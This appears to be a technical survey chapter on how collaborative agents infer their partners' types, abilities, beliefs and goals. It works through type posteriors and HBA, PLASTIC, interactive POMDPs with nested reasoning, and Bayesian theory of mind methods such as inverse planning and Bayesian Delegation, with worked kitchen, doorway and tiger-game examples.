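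A soup is waiting, so the agent begins with the dishes, and the partner fetches onions. The three types gave that action probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing each by their total of 1.8 gives the posterior. In the second round the agent fetches onions and so does the partner. The onion specialist had a 0.8 probability of doing this, and the other two types had 0.1 each. Multiplying each type's two likelihoods gives 0.64, 0.01 and 0.09, and dividing these by their total of 0.74 gives the last column.

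| Type | Likelihood, round 1 | Posterior | Likelihood, round 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion specialist | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Dish specialist | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gap filler | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The agent's own choice made the second observation informative. If the agent had carried dishes again, the onion specialist and the gap filler would probably both have fetched onions, so the odds between them would hardly have changed.

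With payoffs added, HBA can weigh that information against the immediate reward. Suppose the pair earns 1 when the agent carries dishes and the partner fetches onions, 1.3 with the jobs reversed (the agent is quicker with onions), and nothing when both do the same job. In the second round alone, carrying dishes has the higher expected payoff, 0.81 against 0.77. If there is also a third round and no discounting, fetching onions in the second round gives the higher expected total, 1.70 against 1.64. If the partner responds by carrying dishes, the gap filler becomes the most probable type, and the agent can fetch onions again for an expected 1.03 in the third round. If the partner also fetches onions, the agent can switch to dishes for an expected 0.80.

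In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original definition, however, HBA computes the posterior from the actual history and holds it fixed throughout the look-ahead. Such a planner would value onions at 1.58 and dishes at 1.62, so it would carry dishes and learn little. Albrecht and colleagues changed the definition so that the posterior is updated on the imagined history as well. They warn that even then the agent may need to explore deliberately if the look-ahead is short or the agent is still learning new types.

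Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. Each round of the example has four combinations of actions, so ten rounds have about a million possible continuations. In Overcooked, each player has six actions, so each time step has 36 combinations, and the 20 steps that a soup takes to cook have more than 10³¹ continuations. Practical versions therefore look fewer steps ahead or sample continuations. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

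The alternative to planning is to prepare a policy for each type or team and choose among them during the interaction. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* notes that prepared policies work better in large or continuous state spaces, whereas planning works better with new combinations of teammates because each member's type can be considered separately.

### Where the types come from

An expert can write the types by hand, a program can generate them from the rules of the task, or the agent can learn them from earlier partners. Generated libraries are often built using reinforcement learning, with methods such as altered rewards or a genetic algorithm to encourage variety. According to the survey, researchers commonly give every type the same prior probability. A later section discusses how much that choice matters.

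*Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, presents PLASTIC, the best-known system for reusing past teammates. One version, PLASTIC–Model, watches each past teammate for 50,000 steps, fits a decision tree that predicts that teammate's actions, and uses these models to plan by tree search. Barrett and colleagues tested it in a pursuit game in which four predators have to trap a prey on a grid, with teammates from 29 teams that students had written for a class.

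With only four hand-written types, none of them a student's program, the agent's teams caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 times when the agent behaved like its teammates. Models learned from the other 28 teams also beat copying the teammates. A library can evidently be useful without containing the actual partner, at least when everyone shares the same fairly simple goal.

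The other version, PLASTIC-Policy, learns a policy for playing with each past team, then uses the policy for the team that seems most probable. Barrett and colleagues tested it in simulated robot soccer with seven teams from the 2013 RoboCup competition, after 100,000 practice games with each. When the agent had one teammate, the correct team had the highest posterior probability 90% of the time after five games, though that probability took more than 15 games to pass 0.9. An agent that chose among the same policies by how often they led to goals needed about 10,000 games to converge.

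A teammate's moves give evidence at every step, while a game's result is a single noisy number. But the library here always included the current team, and all the teammates in both games were software.

Bayes' rule multiplies each type's weight by p, the probability that the type gave to the observed action. PLASTIC instead multiplies it by 1 − η(1 − p), where η is at most 0.5. One surprising action therefore cannot eliminate a type that is otherwise accurate, but the weights change more slowly. In the second round of the kitchen example, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the onion specialist against the gap filler by 8, and PLASTIC's rule with η = 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.6.

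### Playing with people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on visitors to the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition. The 427 participants were aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17. Of these, 186 played Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each played one 20-round match against HBA and one against an algorithm that learns how often its opponent takes each action. The order was random, and the participants didn't know which opponent was which.

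In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got none. HBA's library had five partner types, including unconditional cooperation and tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. HBA looked up to ten rounds ahead.

HBA's average payoff didn't differ significantly from the rival algorithm's. But in over 28% of HBA's matches, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival algorithm. The two players' combined payoff was significantly higher with HBA, so the benefit went mainly to the people. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute these results to HBA's planning. A frequency counter can predict a person's response only in situations that have come up often, whereas a type such as tit for tat also predicts how the person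 would respond to a run of cooperation that hasn't happened yet.

Rock-Paper-Scissors offers no scope for cooperation and tests only prediction. HBA had a winning rate of 53.71%, against 43.98% for the rival, although the average payoffs again didn't differ significantly. In both games Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replaced the product posterior with a time-weighted sum, because they expected people to switch types. According to HBA's posterior, people went through an average of 4.45 types per match in Prisoner's Dilemma and 8.25 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But the leading type could also have changed every few rounds because none of the types fitted the person well.

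Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, studied a cooperative game called Team Space Fortress. A "bait" spaceship draws fire from a rotating fortress, which opens the fortress's shield so that a "shooter" can hit it from behind. The score is the number of times the pair destroys the fortress in a one-minute game. The researchers built a library of 13 bait and 11 shooter policies. They made some by reinforcement learning with different rewards, some from written rules and some partly by imitating people.

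They then had every bait play with every shooter and tabulated the scores. The policy with the best average was not always the best partner. With one shooter trained on human play, the bait with the best average scored 3.1, while another bait scored 3.5.

To adapt to a person, the agent calculates how well each exemplar policy for that person's role explains a recent window of T actions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

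The method picks the exemplar with the highest value and looks up that exemplar's best partner in the table. Li and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian updating, because an action has no influence once it has left the window. Within the window, however, the method picks the same type that a product posterior with equal priors would rank first, though it doesn't keep the rest of that posterior.

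In the first experiment, 104 people recruited online each played with five fixed agents, and 54 sessions were valid. Teams scored higher when the person played more like the agent's best partner in the table. The correlation was 0.64 when the person played bait and 0.83 when the person played shooter. The table of machine pairings was therefore quite informative about human-agent teams, especially those with a human shooter.

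The second experiment tested adaptation itself. Of 134 recruits, 71 provided usable data over 15 games. Some played with an agent that chose its policy for each game based on the person's behaviour in the previous one. Others played with an agent that kept one randomly chosen policy throughout, or one that switched to a new random policy every game.

With human shooters, the adaptive agent's teams scored 42.3% more than teams whose agent used a new random policy each game, but not significantly more overall than teams whose agent used a fixed random policy. They did better than both groups in games 6 to 8, after which people whose partner had a fixed policy caught up by adapting to it. With human baits, the three groups didn't differ significantly. The agent had classed most of those people as the same type, so it chose the same shooter policy about 90% of the time. An agent can't adapt to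 differences between partners if its library sorts nearly all of them into one type. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the human baits really played alike or the exemplars didn't capture their differences.

### Types that describe ability

A type that specifies behaviour is useful for only one task. Knowing that someone fetches onions doesn't help when the next task is tidying a flat. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a partner by their abilities. A type is a list of abilities, such as picking things up in the kitchen or putting them down in the bedroom, each either present or absent. An action that requires a missing ability leaves the state unchanged. Twenty abilities define more than a million types, and what the agent learns about a partner's abilities in one task applies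 to the next.

A list of abilities doesn't give action probabilities, so the agent has no likelihood to use in a Bayesian update. It first has to work out how a person with those abilities would behave by solving a planning problem for every type it considers. Tisnikar and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation. After each task, the agent draws 500 ability lists from the prior, computes a joint plan for each, and keeps the lists whose planned sequence of states is close enough to the one it observed. It estimates the probability that the person has an ability as the share of kept lists that include it. The agent then plans the next task for both parties but carries out only its own part.

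In a simulated household, the estimates were almost free of error after five tasks. The share of actions that the simulated person had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a mostly able partner, and to below 5% with a more restricted one. In a version of Overcooked with three kinds of partner, the agent assigned fewer impossible jobs, but corrections hardly fell for two of the three. Many plans in that game score about the same, so knowing what a partner can do doesn't determine which plan they will follow.

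Real players made this ambiguity worse. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 15 episodes each while the game blocked some of their actions, then estimated the players' abilities from the recordings. The original method typically kept fewer than ten of the sampled lists per task, because people rarely followed the single plan it computed for each list. An extended version computes up to 50 different plans per list and keeps the list if any of them resembles the person's play. For the three kinds of restriction, the error, as a share of the ten abilities, fell from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27.

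The extended method clearly improves on the original, but its estimates are still inaccurate. Players who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, as did those who couldn't handle plates or deliver dishes. An agent that assumed these players could do everything would have an error of 0.30, barely worse than the extended method's 0.29 and 0.27. Tisnikar and colleagues propose inferring preferences together with abilities, since abilities determine only which plans a partner can carry out.

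## Partners who model us back: interactive POMDPs

A man and a woman reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and the woman stops. She may let everyone through out of habit, or she may expect the man to go first. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until he hesitates. Then she keeps waiting if she stopped out of habit, but if she expected him to go first, she revises that expectation and steps forward, perhaps just as he does.

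Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, developed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for partners who act on their beliefs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard planning model for an agent that has to infer the state from noisy observations. A POMDP treats other people as noise with fixed probabilities, so the agent never learns how they act, however long it watches them.

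Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. The doorway example has two equilibria, one for each person going first, and neither helps someone who doubts that the other person will follow it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead have the agent use a model of its partner to predict the partner's action, then choose the best response. If the partner's action depends on what it expects the agent to do, the model must include the partner's beliefs about the agent. They had self-interested agents in mind, but the mathematics also covers partners who share a reward.

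### Interactive states and nesting levels

The hidden variable in an I-POMDP is an *interactive state*, which combines the physical state s with a model m of the partner. The model contains what the partner has observed so far, a rule that turns those observations into action probabilities, and a description of how the partner's observations arise.

A *subintentional* model gives action probabilities without attributing beliefs or goals to the partner. It fits the woman who always waits, or someone who picks actions at random. An *intentional* model describes a partner who has beliefs, preferences and abilities and, given these, takes the action with the highest expected return. It is equivalent to a type in Harsanyi's games. The partner's beliefs change during the interaction, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The agent can't see or directly alter these beliefs, but it can influence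 them by doing something the partner will notice, such as hesitating.

The partner's beliefs may include beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem computable by stopping this regress at a chosen *nesting level*. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 or subintentional model fits its partner, and a level-2 agent considers level-1 models as well.

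In the doorway, a woman at level 0 could assume that men go first 90% of the time, but she would learn nothing about this man from his hesitation. She has to reason at level 1 to revise her expectation, so he has to reason at level 2 to anticipate that she will. An agent can still mispredict a partner who reasons more deeply than it does.

### The belief update

After each step, the agent updates its probability for every pair of physical state and partner model. Let a be the agent's action, b the partner's, o what the agent observes and ω what the partner observes. A prime marks the values after the step:

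$$P'(s', m') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,\,m} P(s,m) \sum_{b} P(b \mid m)\; T(s' \mid s,a,b)\; O(o \mid s',a,b) \sum_{\omega} O_{p}(\omega \mid s',a,b)\; \mathbf{1}\big[m' = U(m,b,\omega)\big]$$

The agent first predicts the partner's action b from each model m. For an intentional model, it solves the partner's own planning problem and divides the probability P(b | m) equally among the partner's best actions. The transition probability T then gives the probability of each resulting physical state.

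Next the agent updates the partner's beliefs inside the model. It doesn't know what the partner observed, so it considers every possible observation ω and weights each by its probability O_p. The function U returns the model with those beliefs revised, and the bracket equals 1 if that revised model is m′ and 0 otherwise. For a partner at level 1 or above, U is this same formula from the partner's side, one level down.

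Finally, O weights each possibility by how probable it made the agent's own observation.

Suppose the two people in the doorway each want exactly one of them to step forward. The woman who acts on expectations starts with a probability of 0.9 that the man means to go first. She thinks that people who mean to go first hesitate 5% of the time, and people who mean to give way hesitate 95% of the time. When he hesitates, her probability falls to 0.32, so her best action is to step forward. The man starts with even odds between the two explanations of her behaviour and, under each, allows a 10% chance that she does the opposite of what it predicts. If she steps forward, his odds become 9 to 1 that she was acting on an expectation.

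### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The payoff is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears which side the tiger is growling from, with 85% accuracy. Because doors creak, it also hears whether the other agent has opened one, with 90% accuracy. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random. One agent's choice never affects the other's immediate payoff, but opening a door can make everything the other has heard useless.

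Suppose the agent reasons at level 1 and knows everything about its partner except what the partner believes about the tiger. At the start neither knows where the tiger is, and the agent knows this. Opening a door would have an expected payoff of −45, so the agent predicts that its partner will listen. The partner will then give "left" a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which side the partner hears a growl from. The agent also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

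| Tiger's position | Partner's probability for "left" | Agent's prediction | After the agent's own observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

The agent now gives "left" a probability of 0.85, as it would if it were alone. It also now believes, with a probability of about 0.74, that its partner leans the same way.

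If both listen again and the agent hears a second growl from the left, its probability for "left" rises to 0.97. There is now a 70% chance that its partner has also heard two growls from the left. A partner who plans one step at a time opens a door once they are at least 90% sure, so the agent should expect its partner to open the right-hand door next. That would reset the tiger's position, and the agent's information would be out of date.

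An ordinary POMDP can't make this prediction. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's comparison, the POMDP version gave the partner a 10% chance of opening each door at every step. The level-1 agent's expected reward was no higher than the POMDP agent's with one step left, but it was higher with two or three. The gain at two steps came entirely from knowing that the partner would plan differently as the end approached. Tracking the partner's beliefs began to help at three steps.

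The partner in this example is at level 0 and treats the agent as noise, so the game shows the value of tracking a partner's beliefs about the world but doesn't test whether it is worthwhile to track the partner's beliefs about the agent.

### Fixed policies as a special case

The methods in the earlier sections correspond to simple versions of this update. Suppose that both parties see the state and each other's actions, and that every model is a fixed policy that takes no account of the agent. The observation terms are then 1 for what actually happened and 0 for everything else, which removes the sums. A fixed policy contains no beliefs to revise, so m′ equals m. What remains is

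$$P'(m) \;\propto\; P(m)\; \pi_m(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The transition probability cancels as before, so repeating this update over many steps gives the product posterior. The BPD supplies one possible prior over m, and a library of types limits m to a short list.

Since types can depend on the history of play, a designer could add one that waits until the agent hesitates. If everything is visible, any intentional partner whose initial beliefs and preferences are known reduces to a history-dependent type, because the shared history determines what the partner now believes. The I-POMDP is more useful when the partner has seen things the agent hasn't, or when the designer knows what the partner wants but can't list how they would respond to everything the agent might do.

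Intentional models always take a best action, so a single mistake by the partner reduces a model's probability to zero, a problem the BPD was designed to avoid. In the original interactive POMDP framework, the commuter who habitually takes the longer route can appear only as a subintentional model.

### The cost of nesting, and two remedies

To predict a partner, the agent has to solve the partner's planning problem, which may contain further planning problems. With M models at each level, an I-POMDP at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. Planning further ahead also takes more computation. The tiger game has six possible observations per step, so ten steps have about 60 million possible observation sequences. No algorithm can solve the problem in general if the horizon is unlimited.

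Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the full distribution with a sample of concrete guesses, called particles. Their *interactive particle filter* works as follows in the tiger game:

1. Each particle specifies where the tiger is and what the partner believes. The filter solves the partner's planning problem for that belief and samples an action.
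2. It samples the next physical state, then splits the particle into one copy for each thing the partner might hear, with the partner's belief updated accordingly.
3. It weights each copy by the probability of the partner's observation multiplied by that of the agent's own.
4. It draws a new set of particles, of the original size, in proportion to these weights.

For deeper nesting, the partner's belief is itself a set of particles, and the filter runs on those too. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter with a method that evaluates a regular grid of points, using equal numbers of points and particles for similar accuracy. At level 1 of the tiger game, the filter took 0.33 seconds with 1,000 particles and the grid took 85 seconds. At level 2, the filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid took 77 minutes. In a surveillance problem where a drone searches nine sectors for a moving target,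 the filter took about 11 minutes at level 2 with 200 particles, while the grid method could not run.

Sampling reduces the computation at each level, but the total number of particles still grows exponentially with the level. With 500 particles in the tiger game, moving from level 1 to level 2 made the filter almost a thousand times slower. To reduce the computation needed to look ahead, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sample the agent's likely future observations instead of considering them all.

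In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) do much of the computation in advance by training a neural network at each level to propose a few likely hypotheses. They then use planning to check how well each one explains the observed actions. In one test, an observer watches Alice try to put two of ten blocks together while Bob either helps or hinders her. Bob has to infer Alice's goal, so the observer has to infer what Bob thinks it is. There are 90 combinations of goals, but the method needed only six particles to become about as accurate as exact inference. The network that proposed Alice's goals was right only about 17% of the time by itself, but it only had to do better than random sampling because the planning step could reject bad proposals.

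In a second test, the method predicted the actions of drivers at a junction, who can't see every car and may honk to warn others. Nine particles did about as well as the 72 needed for exact inference. In both tests, however, the simulated agents chose their actions by the same kind of nested reasoning that the observer assumed. Jha and colleagues also went no further than level 2.

### How many levels people use

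Behavioural economists study the depth of people's reasoning with *level-k* models, whose numbering differs from that of I-POMDPs. A level-0 player typically chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to random play, and a level-2 player best responds to level 1. An I-POMDP agent at level 0 can act like a level-1 player by treating its partner as random noise. An I-POMDP agent needs nesting level 2 to include a level-2 player among its hypotheses.

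In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) analysed 394 students who each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. For each game, the students picked one of ten strategies. In the first and last games, they also estimated how often other players chose each strategy. The share who fitted only level-2 reasoning rose from 20% in the first game to 33% in the last, while the share who fitted only level-1 reasoning fell from 15% to 8%. Many of the others fitted both levels or neither, and the analysis didn't include higher levels.

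Gill and Rosokha needed the stated beliefs because they couldn't tell a student's level of reasoning from choices alone. One student may always defect because she thinks others play at random, and another because he expects them to defect too. An agent that sees only its partner's actions has the same difficulty.

Estimates of depth also vary with the game. Qu, Doshi and Goodie, in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, write that earlier research found people generally don't reason beyond a single level, but note signs of deeper reasoning in simple competitive games. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, had people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. About 80% of the players adapted successfully to all three. In the fitted model, 79% of them had a maximum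 level of 3.

These players inferred their opponent's level as they played. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, had argued that players with bounded reasoning must do this to respond well. By the same argument, an agent should spread its prior over several levels. But rock-paper-scissors rewards outguessing an opponent, so the results may overstate how deeply people reason about a partner they are trying to help.

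People can also coordinate without much recursion if they share a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) argues that the usual limit of one to three steps applies to reasoning on the spot in unfamiliar situations. In 16 of 20 categories, people scored higher on its measure of convention use than simulated agents did at any of five reasoning levels.

### Recent agents with two levels

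*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) builds the levels into training instead of computing nested beliefs. It first trains simulated partners to adapt to a set of fixed robot policies, then freezes those partners and trains the robot to work with them. The task is a version of Overcooked in which the two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking.

The adaptive partners learned to wait to see which recipe the robot chose, so the robot learned to choose first. With new partners trained the same way, it succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with fixed partners. Nested training also raised the average for five other network designs. In a study with 25 people, the robot's teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for a leading rival method. The robot summarises the interaction in a recurrent network and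 has no explicit posterior over partner models. The results therefore support training with partners who adapt, but they don't show that the robot performs the I-POMDP update.

In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), the agent keeps explicit beliefs about what a person thinks it knows. It updates these beliefs without solving the planning problem, which is the most computationally demanding part of an I-POMDP. The person teaches the agent a card-sorting rule by placing one card at a time. If the person seems to overestimate what the agent has learned, the agent points out which possibility is still open, for example that the rule might concern a card's fill and not its shape.

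In a study with 30 people, this feedback led the teachers to choose more informative cards, and they rated it as more useful than feedback from agents without a model of the teacher's beliefs. The evidence that they needed fewer cards was weak, and the sessions weren't significantly shorter. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task, which many people could teach well whichever agent they had.

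## Goals and beliefs behind the policy: Bayesian theory of mind

A cook who takes a dish from the rack, walks to the pot and waits beside it probably intends to serve the soup. Someone who infers this can predict the cook's next few moves, and how the cook will reach the pot if a trolley blocks the usual way. An agent using *Bayesian theory of mind* likewise infers the goals and beliefs behind its partner's plans, then derives the partner's policy from them.

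The main argument for this approach is that it can describe a policy with few variables. Laidlaw and Dragan's approximation of the BPD used 1,000 numbers to select a policy. If the partner plans, a goal and a few beliefs generate the whole policy, so a few observed actions can yield predictions for states the pair has never reached. Goals also carry over between rooms and tasks. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used an inferred goal to predict how someone would act in a new situation or under changed constraints.

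The intentional models in an I-POMDP also derive actions from beliefs and preferences. Most work on Bayesian theory of mind greatly reduces the computation by leaving out the partner's beliefs about the agent. It also allows the partner to choose imperfectly.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, work backwards from the actions to the goal:

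1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability P(g).
2. Solve the planning problem for each goal. The solution gives Q_g(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then heading for the goal. Every step has a small cost, so shorter routes have higher returns.
3. Convert these returns into a policy π_g that favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one.
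4. Apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions, with π_g as the policy for goal g.

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\{\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\}, \qquad P(g \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_g(a_k \mid s_k)$$

This is the product posterior with one type for each goal. The designer supplies only the goals and a model of the room, and the planner computes the types.

Suppose a cook leaving the pantry is equally likely to be going to the stove or the sink. The left aisle takes four steps to the stove and six to the sink, and the right aisle takes six to the stove and four to the sink. If each step reduces the reward by one and β is 1, the cook turns left with probability 0.88 when going to the stove and 0.12 when going to the sink. A left turn therefore raises the stove's posterior from 0.5 to 0.88. If the right aisle were blocked, the cook would have to turn left for either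 goal, and the posterior would stay at 0.5.

If a trolley in the left aisle now adds four steps and the cook sets out again with the same goal, the agent repeats the planning and predicts a right turn with probability 0.89, although it has only seen the cook turn left.

### Changed minds and errands

Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have posted a letter and now be rushing to her next goal. They built a model for each explanation. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal and detours are noise, in the second the goal can change after any step, and in the third the agent can run an errand on the way to the final goal.

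Three experiments compared the models' predictions with people's judgements about a dot moving through simple mazes. In the first, 16 people judged which of three marked goals the dot was heading for. In the second, 16 people saw a longer part of the path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four routes and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average judgement. It also includes a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move.

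| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible errand | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule nearly matched the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly towards one goal. It failed when people also used the dot's earlier moves to judge its goal. If the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to, even when its latest move fitted two goals equally well.

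In the third experiment, people inferred an errand more readily when the detour was long and when routes from different starting points passed through the same place. Routes that converge like this are probably not accidental, though a single detour could be.

The results support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret movement, but no single model of goals did best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues also fitted the parameters separately for each experiment. An agent's designer would have to choose the right model of goals in advance, or include several and use the posterior to choose among them.

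### Adding beliefs and perception

People act on what they think is true, so their goals alone can't always explain what they do. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs and perception to inverse planning. In the paper's example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appeared.

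For a single action, the model multiplies four probabilities. Let s be the situation, ω what the person sees, b₀ and b₁ their beliefs before and after seeing it, d their desires and a their action:

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,\omega,s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1,d)\; P(b_1 \mid \omega,b_0)\; P(\omega \mid s)\; P(b_0,d,s)$$

The terms, from right to left, are the prior, the probability that the person sees ω from where they stand, the probability that they revise their beliefs in this way, and the probability that they then choose this action. The agent repeats the calculation as the person moves.

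Different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Suppose walking around the building takes four units of effort. The walk is worthwhile if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much more the student would enjoy its food, is greater than four. A 90% chance of a gain of 5 satisfies this condition, and so does a 30% chance of a gain of 15. The agent therefore has to infer beliefs and desires together, and usually needs to observe more than one action to separate them.

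Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 16 people on 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02 when the simulated student knew where every truck was, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when the researchers removed the penalty for walking. A formula based on the direction of movement, with ten fitted weights, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

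In a second experiment, people had to work out where three food carts were from the route of someone who could see them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula, which now had 48 fitted weights. This inference is useful to a collaborator because a partner who walks to a shelf and turns back reveals something about what is on it.

### Bayesian Delegation: who is doing what

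Two cooks sharing a kitchen usually want the same meal, but they may not know which part of the work each is doing. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces *Bayesian Delegation* for this problem. The hypotheses are allocations of cooks to sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting the lettuce on a plate. Two cooks and two sub-tasks give four possible allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same sub-task.

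An allocation h assigns a sub-task h(i) to each cook i. A planner computes a policy for each sub-task, and each agent updates on everyone's actions, including its own:

$$P(h \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\prod_{i}\pi_{h(i)}(a_{i,k}\mid s_k)$$

The prior rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that take less time. At each step, the agent acts on the most probable allocation. If this gives the cooks different sub-tasks, the agent predicts its partner's movements and plans around them. If they share a sub-task, the agent imagines one planner controlling them both and carries out its own part of the joint plan. This allows two cooks to pass food across a counter without agreeing to beforehand. The agent resets the prior whenever someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes available.

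Wang and colleagues tested the method on three recipes in three kitchens, with a limit of 100 time steps. They compared it with four simpler agents. The table shows the average number of steps taken, so lower is better.

| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 58.9 |
| Same prior, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 63.3 |
| Updating from a uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
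| No shared sub-tasks | 71.6 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Greedy: ignores the partner's sub-task | 71.1 | 75.9 | 71.1 |

With two copies of the same agent, most of the advantage came from the prior and from allowing shared sub-tasks. Updating saved only about two steps. It saved more in teams of three and with a greedy partner, whose choices the prior predicted less well. It was particularly useful when a counter divided the kitchen and the cooks had to make a salad, which they could assemble in three orders. Agents that didn't update could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put theirs down.

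Agents using Bayesian Delegation also can't recognise when their own part of a sub-task is over and move on to the next job. For example, a cook's part may be over once it has passed the lettuce across the counter.

In the published version of the study, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people six scenes of two agents cooking and asked which sub-task each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched the participants' judgements better than any of the four simpler agents, with only β fitted to the human data. The participants only watched the agents, so the experiment supports the method as a model of how people infer intentions but does not show how well it would work as a partner for people.

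### Instructions as evidence

A collaborator's request can reveal their goal before anyone moves. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) combined evidence from actions and instructions in a game where a person and a robot have to fetch one of four coloured gems. The person gives one instruction at the start, and the pair use keys to open doors that block their way.

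For each goal, the model works out the best joint plan and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. A language model then estimates the probability of the instruction u, given those steps. This becomes one more factor in the posterior:

$$P(g \mid u, s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; P(g)\;P(u \mid g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_g(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Suppose the person asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The person could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a different door, so the yellow and blue gems become more probable at once. The person's and robot's movements then help distinguish between those two.

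Ying and colleagues recruited 120 people to judge the team's goal in 20 scenes, half of them with the instructions and half without. The model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Instructions also helped people identify the goal sooner. However, the model represents an onlooker and assumes that the person and robot already share a plan. A robot receiving the instruction would still have to infer the plan.

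### Habit, errand or mistaken belief

These methods explain a partner's actions by the partner's goals and beliefs, and treat whatever those don't explain as random error. Once the agent knows the goal and beliefs, seeing an action repeated doesn't change its predictions. Each morning it gives the commuter a 12% probability of taking route A, the longer one, however often the commuter has taken it before.

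If the agent is less sure, it may mistake a habit for a goal. Suppose it assigns a 5% prior probability to the commuter stopping at a bakery on route A, and assumes that someone with this errand takes route A 98% of the time. The posterior probability of the errand rises to 30% after one morning on route A, 78% after two and 97% after three. The agent is then almost certain that the commuter is stopping at the bakery, even if the commuter takes route A only out of habit.

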